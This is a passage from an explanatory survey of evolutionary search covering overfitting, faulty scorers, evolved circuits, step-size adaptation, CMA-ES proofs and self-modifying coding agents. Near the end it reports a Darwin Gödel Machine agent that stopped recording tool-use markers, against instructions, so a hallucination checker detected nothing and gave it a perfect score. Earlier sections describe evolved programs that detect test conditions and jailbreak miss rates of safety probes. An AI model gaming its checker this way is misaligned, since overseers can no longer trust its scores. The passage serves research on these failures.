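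Ishibashi and colleagues also report that more capable models produced cheats more often. They tested Vesper on only one problem, packing 26 circles into a square to maximise the sum of their radii, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, switching to a better model will strengthen the search but also increase the need to check its outputs.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses cases that played no part in the search. If a candidate scores well during the search and badly on new cases, it has probably overfitted.

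Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to design probes for Gemini, Google's language model. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it processes a prompt. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from an existing design, called an attention probe, and scored about 2,500 designs. On test data, the search closed about half the gap between the starting design and a perfect probe.

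In a later comparison, which used different training data and weighted the types of error differently, the evolved probe had an overall error of 2.53 per cent, against 3.53 per cent for the starting design. This gain is useful but smaller than Kramár and colleagues had expected from the scores during the search. The changes in data and weighting may explain some of the shortfall. They believe that another part comes from luck, because the same design gives somewhat different results each time it is trained from a new random start.

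The effect of luck grows with the number of candidates. Suppose all 2,500 designs were equally good and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best score would be about 3.5 points too high on average. Training each design four times and averaging the results would cut this to about 1.75 points. Kramár and colleagues reduced the noise this way, by training each design from several random starts.

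The evolved probe did better than the starting design on some kinds of prompt and worse on others, which the overall figure does not show. The search had used no jailbreaks, and on a set of known ones the evolved probe missed 11.3 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for the starting design. On another set, where a language model had hidden each harmful request in a story, the evolved probe missed 27.6 per cent and the starting design 43.4 per cent. The greatest improvement was on attacks in very long prompts, where the miss rate fell from 87.9 to 4.8 per cent.

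However, the search scored its designs using some long prompts, a type that the main experiments reserved for testing. Kramár and colleagues think this did not affect the results much, because the evolved design also did well with a different model and different data. That is only partly reassuring, since in that test the evolved design came second to the attention probe the search had started from.

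A held-out test also becomes less independent each time someone uses it to improve the set-up. Kramár and colleagues recommend doing a short run, checking the held-out results, changing the scorer and then doing a longer run. This is sensible, but after several rounds the designer has used the held-out results to choose the final version, so getting a fair estimate requires another set of cases that nobody has looked at.

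New test cases do not help if they share the fault of the old ones. The networks that alternated between eating and not eating would pass any number of new tests in which food and poison alternated. The program that returned an empty list would pass with any new numbers to sort, as long as the tests checked only whether the output was in order.

### Repairs that delete the faulty feature

Overfitting and a faulty scorer can also occur together. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the repairs reported for GenProg and two related systems. Most of the repaired programs failed even the tests used in the search, but errors in the software that ran the tests had hidden this. The overwhelming majority of the repairs were wrong, and most amounted to deleting part of what the program was supposed to do.

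A program can pass its test suite after code is deleted because the suite covers only some of the program's uses. Suppose a program crashes when it opens a certain kind of image, and no test requires it to display such an image correctly. Removing the code that opens the image stops the crash, and the program passes every test. Qi and colleagues built a system that could only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct repairs as the earlier repair systems, so those more elaborate searches had gained little from being able to make other kinds of changes.

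Correcting the test software would expose the repairs that failed the original tests. More tests would expose some of the other faulty repairs, but a finite set of tests leaves most possible inputs untried. A programmer who reads a repair can often see at once when it removes a feature, so it matters whether people can understand evolved programs.

### From simulation to real robots

The same problem occurs with robots, because researchers usually evolve their controllers in simulation to save time. In *AutoMoDe* (2014), Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues compared two ways of designing controllers for swarms of small wheeled robots. One method evolved a neural network, while the other could only choose, adjust and combine simple behaviours that people had written in advance. The evolved networks did better in simulation, but they lost much more of their performance on real robots and did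 worse there than the controllers built from prewritten behaviours.

Francesca and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A neural network has enough freedom to adapt to details of the simulator that do not hold for real robots, while a controller built from ready-made behaviours has less. But this restriction also rules out any solution that needs a behaviour the designer left out. Physical tests can also mislead if they all take place under the same conditions, as with an evolved circuit that worked only on one chip at the laboratory's temperature.

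Varying the conditions during the search makes a controller less likely to depend on one particular set of them. A simulator can change the friction, sensor noise and starting position between evaluations, so that a controller scores well only if it copes with all the variations. But this protects only against differences the designer thought to vary. If every simulated floor is flat, for example, changing the friction will not prepare a robot for a slope.

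A test can miss failures even when its conditions match real use, if each candidate is tested only once. In Lehman and colleagues' collection, Charles Ofria describes evolving small programs that copied themselves, which he wanted to keep from copying any faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Because the test always used the same inputs, programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs.

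Ofria then used the same random mixture of inputs in the test as in the main environment. Copying speeds still rose, because programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the main environment. Ten independent tests would have let through only about one such program in 1,000, but programs that performed the tasks less often would have passed more easily.

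He eventually solved the problem by monitoring the programs in the main environment and removing any that would have outpaced their ancestors. This avoids the difference between testing and use, but a faulty candidate is already running when the fault appears. That was acceptable for programs that existed only inside a computer, but it would not be for Feldt's aircraft brakes.

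## Understanding an evolved solution

Reading an evolved solution can reveal faults that its tests missed, but that is only part of understanding it. People who ask for "interpretability" may want to know how the solution works, why the search arrived at it, or what it will do in a case nobody has tried.

Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. The sorting program that always returned an empty list is easy to read, and anyone can predict its output for any input. But to understand why the search produced it, a reader has to look at the tests, which checked only whether the output was in order. With other solutions, people can predict the behaviour quite well without knowing what causes it.

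### Thompson's tone detector

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit of this kind. Thompson evolved it on a field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. He used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, and each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set what the cells did and how they connected to their neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

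This would be easy with a clock to time the incoming waves, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone takes 20,000 times as long.

A genetic algorithm loaded each of its 50 candidate circuits onto the real chip, played it two tones in random order over ten half-second bursts, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

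To find which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that fixed cells at constant values one by one and undid any change that made the circuit worse. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Fixing one of them severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used the result it computed. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, so the wiring diagram does not fully show how the circuit works.

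Testing cells one at a time can also mislead. Some cells had so little effect that the program fixed them without detecting any loss, but fixing all of them together made the circuit noticeably worse. If a test detects only losses above 0.5 per cent, for example, ten cells that each contribute 0.1 per cent will look useless. Thompson had to check these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

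Predicting the circuit's behaviour was easier. Thompson measured its response to frequencies from about 0.6 to 31 kHz. At 31 °C, it gave a steady 5 volts above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below 1.6 kHz. At frequencies in between, it switched rapidly between the two voltages. Anyone with these measurements can predict the response to a 6 kHz tone, which was not used to evolve the circuit, without knowing how the circuit measures time.

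However, the prediction holds only under the conditions of the measurement. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone sometimes dropped to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly only over the range of about 10 degrees in which it had evolved.

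Thompson also suspected that the circuit depended on the exact properties of its own chip. He did not try a second chip in this experiment, but he loaded the circuit into a different region of the same one, and its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

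The history of the run helps explain why the search arrived at this circuit. Earlier attempts had failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson also had to adjust the score so that circuits that only copied their input earned nothing, because the search otherwise got stuck on them. By generation 1,100, the best circuit handled the 1 kHz tone almost perfectly. By generation 1,400, strange waveforms had replaced that neat behaviour, and the search gradually improved them into the final solution.

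*Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (Harvey and Thompson, 1997) analyses the run in more depth. According to Thompson, the candidates had become genetically similar before their scores began to rise, which contradicts the usual view that a search needs variety to make progress. These findings do not explain what the unconnected cells do.

### How useless code builds up

Genetic programming tends to produce programs full of code that has no effect, a problem known as bloat. This makes them harder to read, even though people usually regard formulas, rules and source code as more readable than circuits or neural networks.

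A mutation that replaces one part of a program at random will almost always do damage if the program has ten parts and needs all of them. If the program also has ten useless parts, half of all mutations will hit one of those and leave the score unchanged. Its offspring are therefore more likely to keep a good score, so selection can favour useless code.

Thompson notes that genetic algorithms like his can similarly favour designs that mutations seldom harm. He suggests this may be why so few of his circuit's cells contributed to its behaviour.

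Simplifying a formula can remove useless code, but it takes some care. Here is an invented example of the kind of formula that genetic programming produces:

(x × y) ÷ y + (z − z) × sin(x + 7) + max(0, x²)

Since z − z is always zero, the middle term disappears, including the sine. A square is never negative, so max(0, x²) is x². Multiplying by y and then dividing by y changes nothing, which leaves x + x².

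The last step is wrong if y is zero. Many genetic programming systems avoid crashes by returning a fixed value, such as 1, for any division by zero. With 1 as that value, the original formula gives 1 + 9 = 10 when x is 3 and y is 0, while the simplified one gives 3 + 9 = 12. If no test case had y equal to zero, the two formulas would get the same score, although the search tested only the original.

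Readers can also misjudge rules. Hodjat's team had a correct set that looked too short to work. Even with a complete listing of a program, people may not be able to predict what it will do. Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. People may therefore still have to test a readable program on new cases, as Kramár and colleagues did with their evolved probes, or use a separate checker to prove a property of it, as Jain and colleagues do for spacecraft controllers.

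### Reading evolved ranking functions

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) gives a detailed example of a mathematician reading what AlphaEvolve produced. The solutions of an equation can form a shape with singular points, such as the point where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove these points by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a value that is calculated from the current shape and keeps falling but cannot fall forever.

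Nobody knows a general ranking function for number systems of positive characteristic, such as those in which 1 + 1 + 1 = 0. Bérczi built a simplified simulator that describes each shape by 26 numbers, called features. AlphaEvolve had to find a function of these features whose best value so far improved at least once in every five steps.

In the first few runs, some functions relied on a loophole. They used the number of exceptional divisors, the extra pieces that blow-ups create, to track how many steps had passed. A function that returns minus the number of steps decreases at every step, whatever happens to the shape, so it gives no reason to think the process will end.

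Bérczi responded by limiting the function's inputs to the current state and checking that the same input always gave the same output. The second check alone would not catch the trick of returning minus the step count, because the same count always gives the same output.

The successful functions still use a feature that adds up the multiplicities of the current exceptional divisors. Under the simulator's rules, this total grows with each successive blow-up in the same direction, so it still partly counts the steps. Bérczi's reason for including it is that exceptional divisors also record past blow-ups in established methods. A reader can see from the formula that the functions use this partial count, but needs mathematical judgement to decide whether using it is legitimate.

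The first successful function met the five-step condition on all 71 test shapes. It includes a weighted sum of four quantities, with weights 284,669,250; 5,581,750; 250; and 1. These weights suggest an order of priority, in which each quantity matters only if the ones before it are tied. Bérczi tried replacing the sum with such an ordered list, which would be easier to use in a proof. But GPT-5.2 Pro found a shape outside the test set on which the list went more than ten steps without improving.

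The sum and the ordered list are not equivalent. The first weight is 51 times the second, and the second quantity can range from −50 to 50. In the sum, a fall of 60 in the second quantity therefore outweighs a rise of 1 in the first, whereas in the ordered list any change in the first quantity takes priority. Bérczi still conjectures that the list works for a narrower family of shapes.

AlphaEvolve then evolved a function that returns five whole numbers, compared in order. It too succeeded on all 71 shapes and failed on a new one, but this time the readable form helped explain the failure. At one step the third and fourth numbers had improved on the best so far, but the second had risen from 915 to 999, so the step did not count as an improvement. Bérczi added this shape and others to the tests, making 100 in all, and within about four hours AlphaEvolve found a third function that succeeded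 on every one. He stresses that the evidence for it is still only a finite set of computations.

The third function is harder to read, and some of its code comments are wrong. The comments describe four features differently from the paper's table. For example, feature 13 is the largest exponent among certain terms, but the comment labels it a secondary problem with the Jacobian, which concerns derivatives.

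Variable names can also mislead. One term, a "catastrophe" coefficient multiplied by an exponential, stays between about 1,010 and 6,070, although it sounds as if it could grow without limit. The coefficient is always between 1,000 and 2,000, and the exponent is always between 0.01 and 1.11.

The function also contains useless code. In three places it calculates max(0, tanh(...)), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1 without changing its sign. In two of these places, the input to tanh is a sum of features that cannot be negative, so taking the maximum with zero does nothing. A reader can see this only by checking how the features are defined.

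### Explaining the search

Other tools describe the search rather than its result. *Behaviour Space Analysis of LLM-driven Meta-heuristic Discovery* (2025) cites one of them, the search trajectory networks of Ochoa, Malan and Blum. To draw such a network, a program divides the possible candidates into regions, then marks a point for each region the run's best candidate passes through and an arrow for each move between regions.

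Combining several runs in one map shows where they meet and where they get stuck. If 22 of 30 runs end in one region and the other eight end in another with worse scores, the second region probably contains a local optimum. The map shows how the runs reached each region, but not how the solutions there work.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much the score changes when one variable changes. This can show which parts of a design matter most, but changing one variable at a time misses the effects of changing several together. On the Rosenbrock function, for example, changing either variable alone can make the score worse even where changing both would improve it.

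In *Performance and Explainability Requirements of Evolutionary Algorithms in Real-World Physics-Informed Optimization*, Stegherr, Heider and colleagues (2026) describe what experts on five practical problems want from such explanations. The problems include simulating a robot arm, placing fibre patches in a composite part, and two kinds of medical imaging. All five need some explanation, and without one the experts would prefer conventional methods, even if these might be less efficient.

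On three of the problems, the experts wanted to know how the search reached its result, and on four they wanted an explanation of the result itself, such as how each variable influenced it. None thought it important to analyse how scores vary across the space of candidates, although some became more interested after learning what such an analysis could show.

The robot-arm expert would trust a solution more if the search had explored much of the space. This is a weak reason for trust when there are many variables. The neural networks in that problem have between 50 and 1,500 parameters. Even with 50, halving each parameter's range creates about 10^15 regions, and a search with a million evaluations can visit at most one in a billion of them.

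Stegherr and colleagues know of no complex real-world problem on which anyone has used the explanation methods they recommend. They report what experts ask for, but did not test whether explanations help people make better decisions. A direct test could give only one of two groups an explanation, then ask both to predict what the solution will do in new cases. Participants would have to commit to their predictions before seeing the results, because people tend to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they know it, as Lehman and colleagues point out.

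## Searches that adjust their own settings

Every search has settings, such as mutation rate, population size or step length. A search is harder to predict if these settings change while it runs.

The simplest choice is to fix a setting in advance, like the (1+1) EA's mutation rate of 1/n. A rule can also change the setting based on the search's progress, for example by shortening the steps after many failures. Settings can also evolve along with the candidates. Each candidate carries its own step size, and each offspring inherits a slightly altered copy and uses it to mutate. Suppose a parent with step size 1 has two offspring with step sizes 0.7 and 1.4. Selection compares only their scores, so it acts on the step sizes indirectly. If the first offspring wins, its step size of 0.7 survives with it, even if that step size is poor and the offspring won by luck.

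Self-adaptation, in the broad sense, covers both kinds of change during a run, but many researchers use the word only for settings that evolve. In both cases the procedure that changes the settings stays the same, unlike in programs that rewrite themselves.

### The one-fifth rule

Evolution strategies are evolutionary algorithms whose candidates are lists of numbers. The simplest keeps one candidate and changes each of its numbers by a random amount drawn from a bell curve, whose width is the step size. On a smooth function, about half of all directions improve the score, so very short steps succeed almost half the time, but each success gains little. Very long steps overshoot and rarely succeed. The success rate therefore indicates whether the steps are too short or too long.

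The one-fifth rule lengthens the steps if more than a fifth of attempts succeed and shortens them if fewer do. One version multiplies the step size by 1.5 after a success and by 1.5^(−1/4), or about 0.904, after a failure. One success and four failures then give

1.5 × (1.5^(−1/4))^4 = 1.5 × 1.5^(−1) = 1,

so the step size ends where it began. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the logarithm of the step size changes on average by

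ln 1.5 × (p − (1 − p)/4) = ln 1.5 × (5p − 1)/4

per attempt, which is zero when p is 1/5.

| Successes in ten attempts | Step size multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.66 |
| 5 | 4.57 |

The user therefore does not need to know the right scale in advance. A step size that starts 1,000 times too small reaches the right size in about 45 attempts if half of them succeed.

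### CMA-ES

A search with a single step size takes steps of the same average length in every direction. In a narrow valley, the steps must be short enough for the steep sides, so progress along the floor is slow. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns the shape of the distribution from which it draws candidates. It stores a mean m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, a table that sets how widely candidates spread in each direction and which variables tend to change together.

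Gissler (2024), in *Convergence proof of CMA-ES*, sets out the cycle:

1. Draw a number of candidates from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C.
2. Rank them by score.
3. Move the mean to a weighted average of the best ones.
4. Adjust σ according to how far the mean has moved over recent cycles.
5. Adjust C so that steps like the recent successful ones become more likely.

For the fourth step, the algorithm keeps a path p, which is a fading sum of the mean's recent moves:

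p_new = (1 − c) × p + √(c(2 − c)) × (latest move of the mean, rescaled).

The constant c sets how quickly old moves fade. The rescaling removes the effect of σ and C, so that purely random moves would give the path a known average length L. The new step size is

σ_new = σ × exp(a × (length of p_new ÷ L − 1)),

where a is another constant. If the mean keeps moving the same way, its moves add up and the path grows longer than L. With a path twice as long as L and a equal to 0.3, σ grows by 35 per cent. If successive moves cancel out, the path is short and σ shrinks.

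The covariance matrix changes by the formula

C_new = (1 − c₁ − c₂) × C + c₁ × qqᵀ + c₂ × (weighted average of yyᵀ over the best candidates).

Here y is a candidate's step from the old mean, divided by σ, and yyᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of y. The vector q is a second path, much like p. The constants c₁ and c₂ set how fast C changes.

Suppose there are two variables, the mean is (0, 0), σ is 1 and C starts with the same spread in every direction. The best two candidates are (1, 2) and (2, 1), with equal weights, so the mean moves to (1.5, 1.5). For simplicity, let c₁ be 0 and c₂ be 0.2. The new C has a variance of 1.3 for each variable and a covariance of 0.4 between them. The spread grows by 30 per cent along the diagonal, where both variables rise together, and shrinks by 5 per cent at right angles to it. The bee colony changes one variable at a time and so cannot follow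 a diagonal, which is why it performed poorly on the Rosenbrock function.

On bowl-shaped quadratic functions, C comes close to a multiple of the inverse Hessian, according to *Global linear convergence of Evolution Strategies with recombination on scaling-invariant functions* (2021). The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the function curves, so its inverse gives long steps where the function curves gently. *Convergence analysis of CMA-ES* (Gissler, 2024) shows single runs on such functions. CMA-ES took roughly 250 iterations to reach a score near 10^−14 when the curvature was equal in all directions, and roughly 600 when curvatures differed by a factor of up to a million. It presumably used most of the extra iterations to learn the shape.

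### What the convergence proofs cover

Evolution strategies typically converge linearly, which means the distance to the optimum shrinks on average by a constant factor per iteration. If the factor is 0.9, each additional correct decimal digit takes about 22 iterations.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of candidates, so cubing every score would change nothing. In *A Superlinearly Convergent Evolution Strategy*, Glasmachers (2025) says this makes the method more robust, but notes that Teytaud and Gelly proved that no method based on rankings can converge faster than linearly. He built a hybrid that also uses the score values, and in his experiments it converged faster than that on smooth convex problems.

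Gissler proved that CMA-ES itself converges linearly on ellipsoidal functions, whose contours are ellipses, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, around a single optimum. The proof divides the distance from the mean to the optimum by the current step size. If this ratio settles into a stable random pattern, the distance and the step size must shrink at the same rate. Gissler first proves linear convergence for circular contours, given suitable settings. The result then extends to every ellipse, because stretching the space and the starting distribution together doesn't change how the algorithm behaves.

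Two other results are more limited. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) proves some of the properties needed to establish linear convergence, and shows that linear convergence follows if the rest hold. *Operator Calculus for Population-Based Optimization* (2026) proves convergence for the average motion of methods like CMA-ES, but not for the random steps of an actual run. In its test with random steps, fewer than half of the runs stayed in the region the proof covers, although the runs' median progress matched the theory.

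All the proofs based on this ratio needed a scaling-invariant function. On such a function, if one point is better than another, it stays better when both move towards or away from the optimum by the same factor. This rules out functions with several local optima, which are the ones people usually want to optimize.

The latest proof removes that restriction, but for a simpler algorithm. Gissler (2026), in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima*, analyses a strategy that adapts its step size but has no covariance matrix, and bases each change of step size on the latest move alone. The theorem needs three sets of assumptions:

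- **The function.** Around some local minimum, it must have second derivatives that vary smoothly, and it must curve upwards in every direction. Elsewhere it can have any shape, with any number of other minima.
- **The settings.** The new mean must use at most half of the candidates and give better ones at least as much weight as worse ones. On a constant slope, the step size must grow on average. The mean must also move by small enough fractions, and the step size must change slowly enough.
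- **The start.** The search must begin close enough to the minimum, with a small enough step size.

The search then converges linearly to that minimum with probability at least 1 − ε. The user can choose any ε above zero, but a smaller ε may require a closer start and shorter steps. The theorem guarantees that suitable starting values exist but doesn't specify them. Convergence can't be certain, because a normally distributed step always has some chance of taking the search out of the valley.

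The proof compares two searches that use the same random draws, one on the real function and the other on the quadratic bowl that matches it at the minimum. As long as both searches rank their candidates in the same order, they make identical moves. As the steps get shorter, the function resembles the bowl more closely, and differences in ranking become rare so quickly that the chance of even one in an endless run is small.

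The theorem doesn't require the minimum to be a good one. Gissler tested the algorithm on the Rastrigin function with ten variables, starting 0.05 from a minimum with a step size of 0.01. The runs converged at the predicted rate both to the global minimum, which scores 0, and to a local minimum that scores about 2. A poor start can also prevent convergence. CMA-ES stalled on one docking problem because its initial step size was too large.

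### When adaptation fails

Shrinking steps help a search converge on a minimum but make that minimum harder to leave. In 2001 Rudolph proved that a search that keeps one candidate and adapts its steps can have a positive probability of never leaving a local optimum.

The one-fifth rule shows how this happens. Suppose a search over a single number is exactly at a local optimum and can improve only by raising the number by more than 1 in one step. With a fixed step size of 0.5, each attempt has a 2.3 per cent chance of doing so, and the search escapes after 44 attempts on average. Under the one-fifth rule, every failure shortens the steps, so the chance of escape falls from 2.3 per cent on the first attempt to 1.3 per cent on the second, 0.7 per cent on the third and 0.01 per cent on the seventh. These chances add up to less than 5 per cent over an endless run, so the search has about a 95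 per cent chance of never escaping.

Rudolph's earlier convergence proof does not apply here because it assumed a fixed mutation rate, which gave every jump a constant chance of occurring. A minimum step size would restore eventual convergence, much as a minimum pheromone value does in ant colony algorithms. But once the search needed steps smaller than that minimum, it could no longer improve its accuracy efficiently.

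Mario Hevia Fajardo and Dirk Sudholt found a different failure in a search that adjusts its population size. In each round, the search creates mutated copies of one parent and replaces the parent with the best copy, even if that copy is worse. If the best copy is better than the parent, the search divides the number of copies by a factor F. Otherwise it multiplies the number by F^(1/s). The number of copies stays level overall when one round in every s + 1 improves on the parent, so s = 4 gives the one-fifth rule.

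On OneMax, the search provably takes order n log n evaluations if the constant s is below 1. It takes exponential time if s is at least 18 and F is at most 1.5.

With s at 18, the number of copies holds steady when one round in 19 succeeds. On 100 bits, while 13 or more are wrong, even a single copy is better than its parent more often than that. The rule therefore cuts the number of copies to one before the search reaches the harder part of the problem, where it needs more. With only one copy, the search accepts whatever mutation produces. When most bits are right, random flips damage more of them than they repair, so the search drifts back towards strings with about half the bits wrong.

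With s just below 1, slightly more than half of all rounds must succeed. When 13 bits are wrong, this takes about 13 copies, and the chance that all of them are worse than the parent is only about 1 in 3,000. Both versions use the same rule on the same problem, and a user cannot tell from the formula that the value of s matters so much.

### Remembering mutation rates that worked

Adaptation can also have a proven benefit. Most rules adjust a single current value, so they lose a mutation rate that worked earlier and have to find it again. *A Flexible Evolutionary Algorithm With Dynamic Mutation Rate Archive* (Krejca and Witt, 2024) proposes a search that stores several rates, each the exact number of bits to flip.

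Whenever a rate produces an improvement, the algorithm adds that rate to an archive. With the recommended settings, it picks its next rate from the archive at least half the time. Otherwise it can pick any rate, but smaller ones are more likely. The algorithm counts each archived rate's failures and drops the rate when the count reaches a limit. If the archive becomes empty, the algorithm tries the next higher rate.

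Krejca and Witt prove that the expected time on Jump with a gap of k bits is about twice the number of ways to choose k bits from n, provided the gap is not too wide. For a gap of three in 100 bits, this is about 323,000 evaluations, compared with 2.65 million for the (1+1) EA.

The archive itself helps most on a function with many gaps of alternating widths. Stagnation detection, an older method, tries one-bit flips until it has almost certainly found no improvement, then two-bit flips, and so on. On 100 bits, there are 5,050 ways to flip one or two bits, and the method has to rule these out again before crossing each three-bit gap. Remembering only the last successful rate does not solve the problem if the next gap has a different width, but the archive can hold both rates. Krejca and Witt prove that, on this function, the search with an archive is faster than stagnation detection by more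 than any polynomial factor, and faster by a power of log n than a method that draws its rate from a fixed distribution with occasional large values.

This function was designed to show the archive's benefit, so the result does not establish how often real problems repeat the same few gaps. When a problem does not repeat them, the archive adds little to the running time. The algorithm still takes order n log n evaluations on OneMax and order n² on LeadingOnes, like the (1+1) EA.

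### What a designer can predict

A designer can sometimes prove whether raising a setting will shorten the search on average. Wang (2026), in *Signed Sensitivity of Expected Hitting Time to Mutation Rate*, does this for the (1+1) EA with a mutation rate of c/n. On OneMax, raising c towards 1 shortens the expected time from every starting string except the optimum.

The effect of changing c from 1 depends on how many bits are wrong at the start. If one bit of 100 is wrong, the expected time is 329 evaluations at c = 0.5, 270 at c = 1 and 369 at c = 2, and c = 1 is the best value. If more bits are wrong, raising c slightly above 1 helps, because one mutation can then correct several bits. For a random starting string, the best fixed rate is therefore always slightly higher than the standard 1/n, although earlier work shows that 1/n is optimal in the limit as strings become very long.

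When bits have different weights, the expected search time is harder to calculate exactly because the search no longer depends only on the number of wrong bits. Wang instead uses certificates. A program starts with approximate values for the expected time and its slope, the rate at which that time changes with c. It then checks how far these values are from satisfying the exact equations and uses the discrepancy to bound the error. If the slope would be negative even with the largest possible error, raising c must shorten the expected search time. The finite checks use exact fractions, so rounding cannot change the answer.

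One certificate of this kind, for a six-bit function with c within about a thousandth of 1, proves the direction of the effect for 57 of the 63 non-optimal starting strings. Wang's separate hand proof covers a family of weighted functions for every even n from 8 upwards. For 100 bits, it guarantees that raising c from 0.25 to 0.5 saves evaluations on average, but the guaranteed minimum saving is small, at 14 evaluations.

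Many adaptive rules use only the success rate, but the success rate alone does not determine the running time. Wang compares OneMax with the binary-number problem BinVal on three bits. At any mutation rate, a mutation from 000 is as likely to improve the score on OneMax as on BinVal. But at a rate of 1/3, the search needs 8.59 steps on average to reach 111 on OneMax and 8.66 on BinVal. The search accepts different later changes on the two functions.

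Predictions about averages and probabilities do not extend to the path of a single run. Under the one-fifth rule, if two runs start identically but only one succeeds on its first attempt, their step sizes then differ by a factor of 1.66. That difference changes where they search next, and so which later attempts succeed. A designer can replay a run by using the same random seed, but no one can learn its path without first running it.

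The designer also generally cannot predict which optimum a run will find. Gissler estimated the chance of reaching the Rastrigin function's global minimum by making 500 runs for each combination of starting distance and step size. If half the runs for a combination succeed, the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, but the next run is still about as likely to fail as to succeed.

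The designer has firmer control over the limits on a setting than over its value. A program written to keep its step size at or above 0.01 will do so in every run, whatever the scores. Choosing a good limit still requires some knowledge of the problem, such as how far apart good solutions are.

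## Searches that rewrite their own procedure

CMA-ES adjusts its step size and covariance matrix throughout a run, but the formulas that adjust them never change. A search rewrites its own procedure if the programs it evolves include the one that proposes the next changes. AlphaEvolve can do this in part, since users can let it rewrite the instructions in its own prompts, but it mostly evolves programs for other tasks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that in several earlier systems, a language model mutates programs without rewriting the system's own procedure for improving them.

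Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict version of the idea, the Gödel machine, in 2003. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains, the machine may change any of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. In practice, nobody can prove this for most changes. For example, an extra testing tool might help a program that writes code, or it might confuse the program's language model.

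### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. Each candidate is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The search keeps the language model fixed and evolves the harness, the code around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and order of work. Because the harness is code, a coding agent can edit it.

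The run starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each round then has five steps:

1. The search draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
2. A language model reads the parent's logs from earlier tests and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
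4. The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks and is scored by the share it solves.
5. The archive keeps the new agent if it runs and can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at the third step, so improvements could build on one another.

The archive gives weaker agents a real chance of being selected. Under a similar selection rule that the group used in 2026, if the three best agents average 50 per cent, an agent that scores 50 per cent and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30 per cent and has none gets 0.12.

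After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The standard error of a 50 per cent score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, so luck can explain only a little of the gain. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark.

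The changes were fairly ordinary software improvements. The agents learned to view part of a file and replace a few words instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The changes also helped when Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

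Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making all the changes, and its gains soon tapered off. A version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse too. The line of agents leading to the best one on SWE-bench included two that scored lower than their parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

### A perfect score without a solution

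A separate experiment aimed to stop a language model from inventing the results of tools it had not used. The agent's code recorded a marker whenever it used a tool. The scorer detected made-up results by checking for such markers in the model's own text.

One agent earned the maximum score of 2 after only two modifications, without fixing the underlying problem. Its code no longer recorded the markers, although the instructions said to leave them alone, so the scorer had nothing to detect. Another agent reached 1.67 legitimately, so a user who took the highest score would have chosen the wrong agent.

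Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and report that this kind of specification gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. Hiding the code was not enough here because the checker relied on a signal from code that the agents could edit.

### Later systems

The Darwin Gödel Machine leaves much of its procedure fixed, including how it selects parents and the instructions for proposing a new feature. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes more of this procedure editable. A hyperagent combines a program that does the task with a program that modifies agents, and it can rewrite both.

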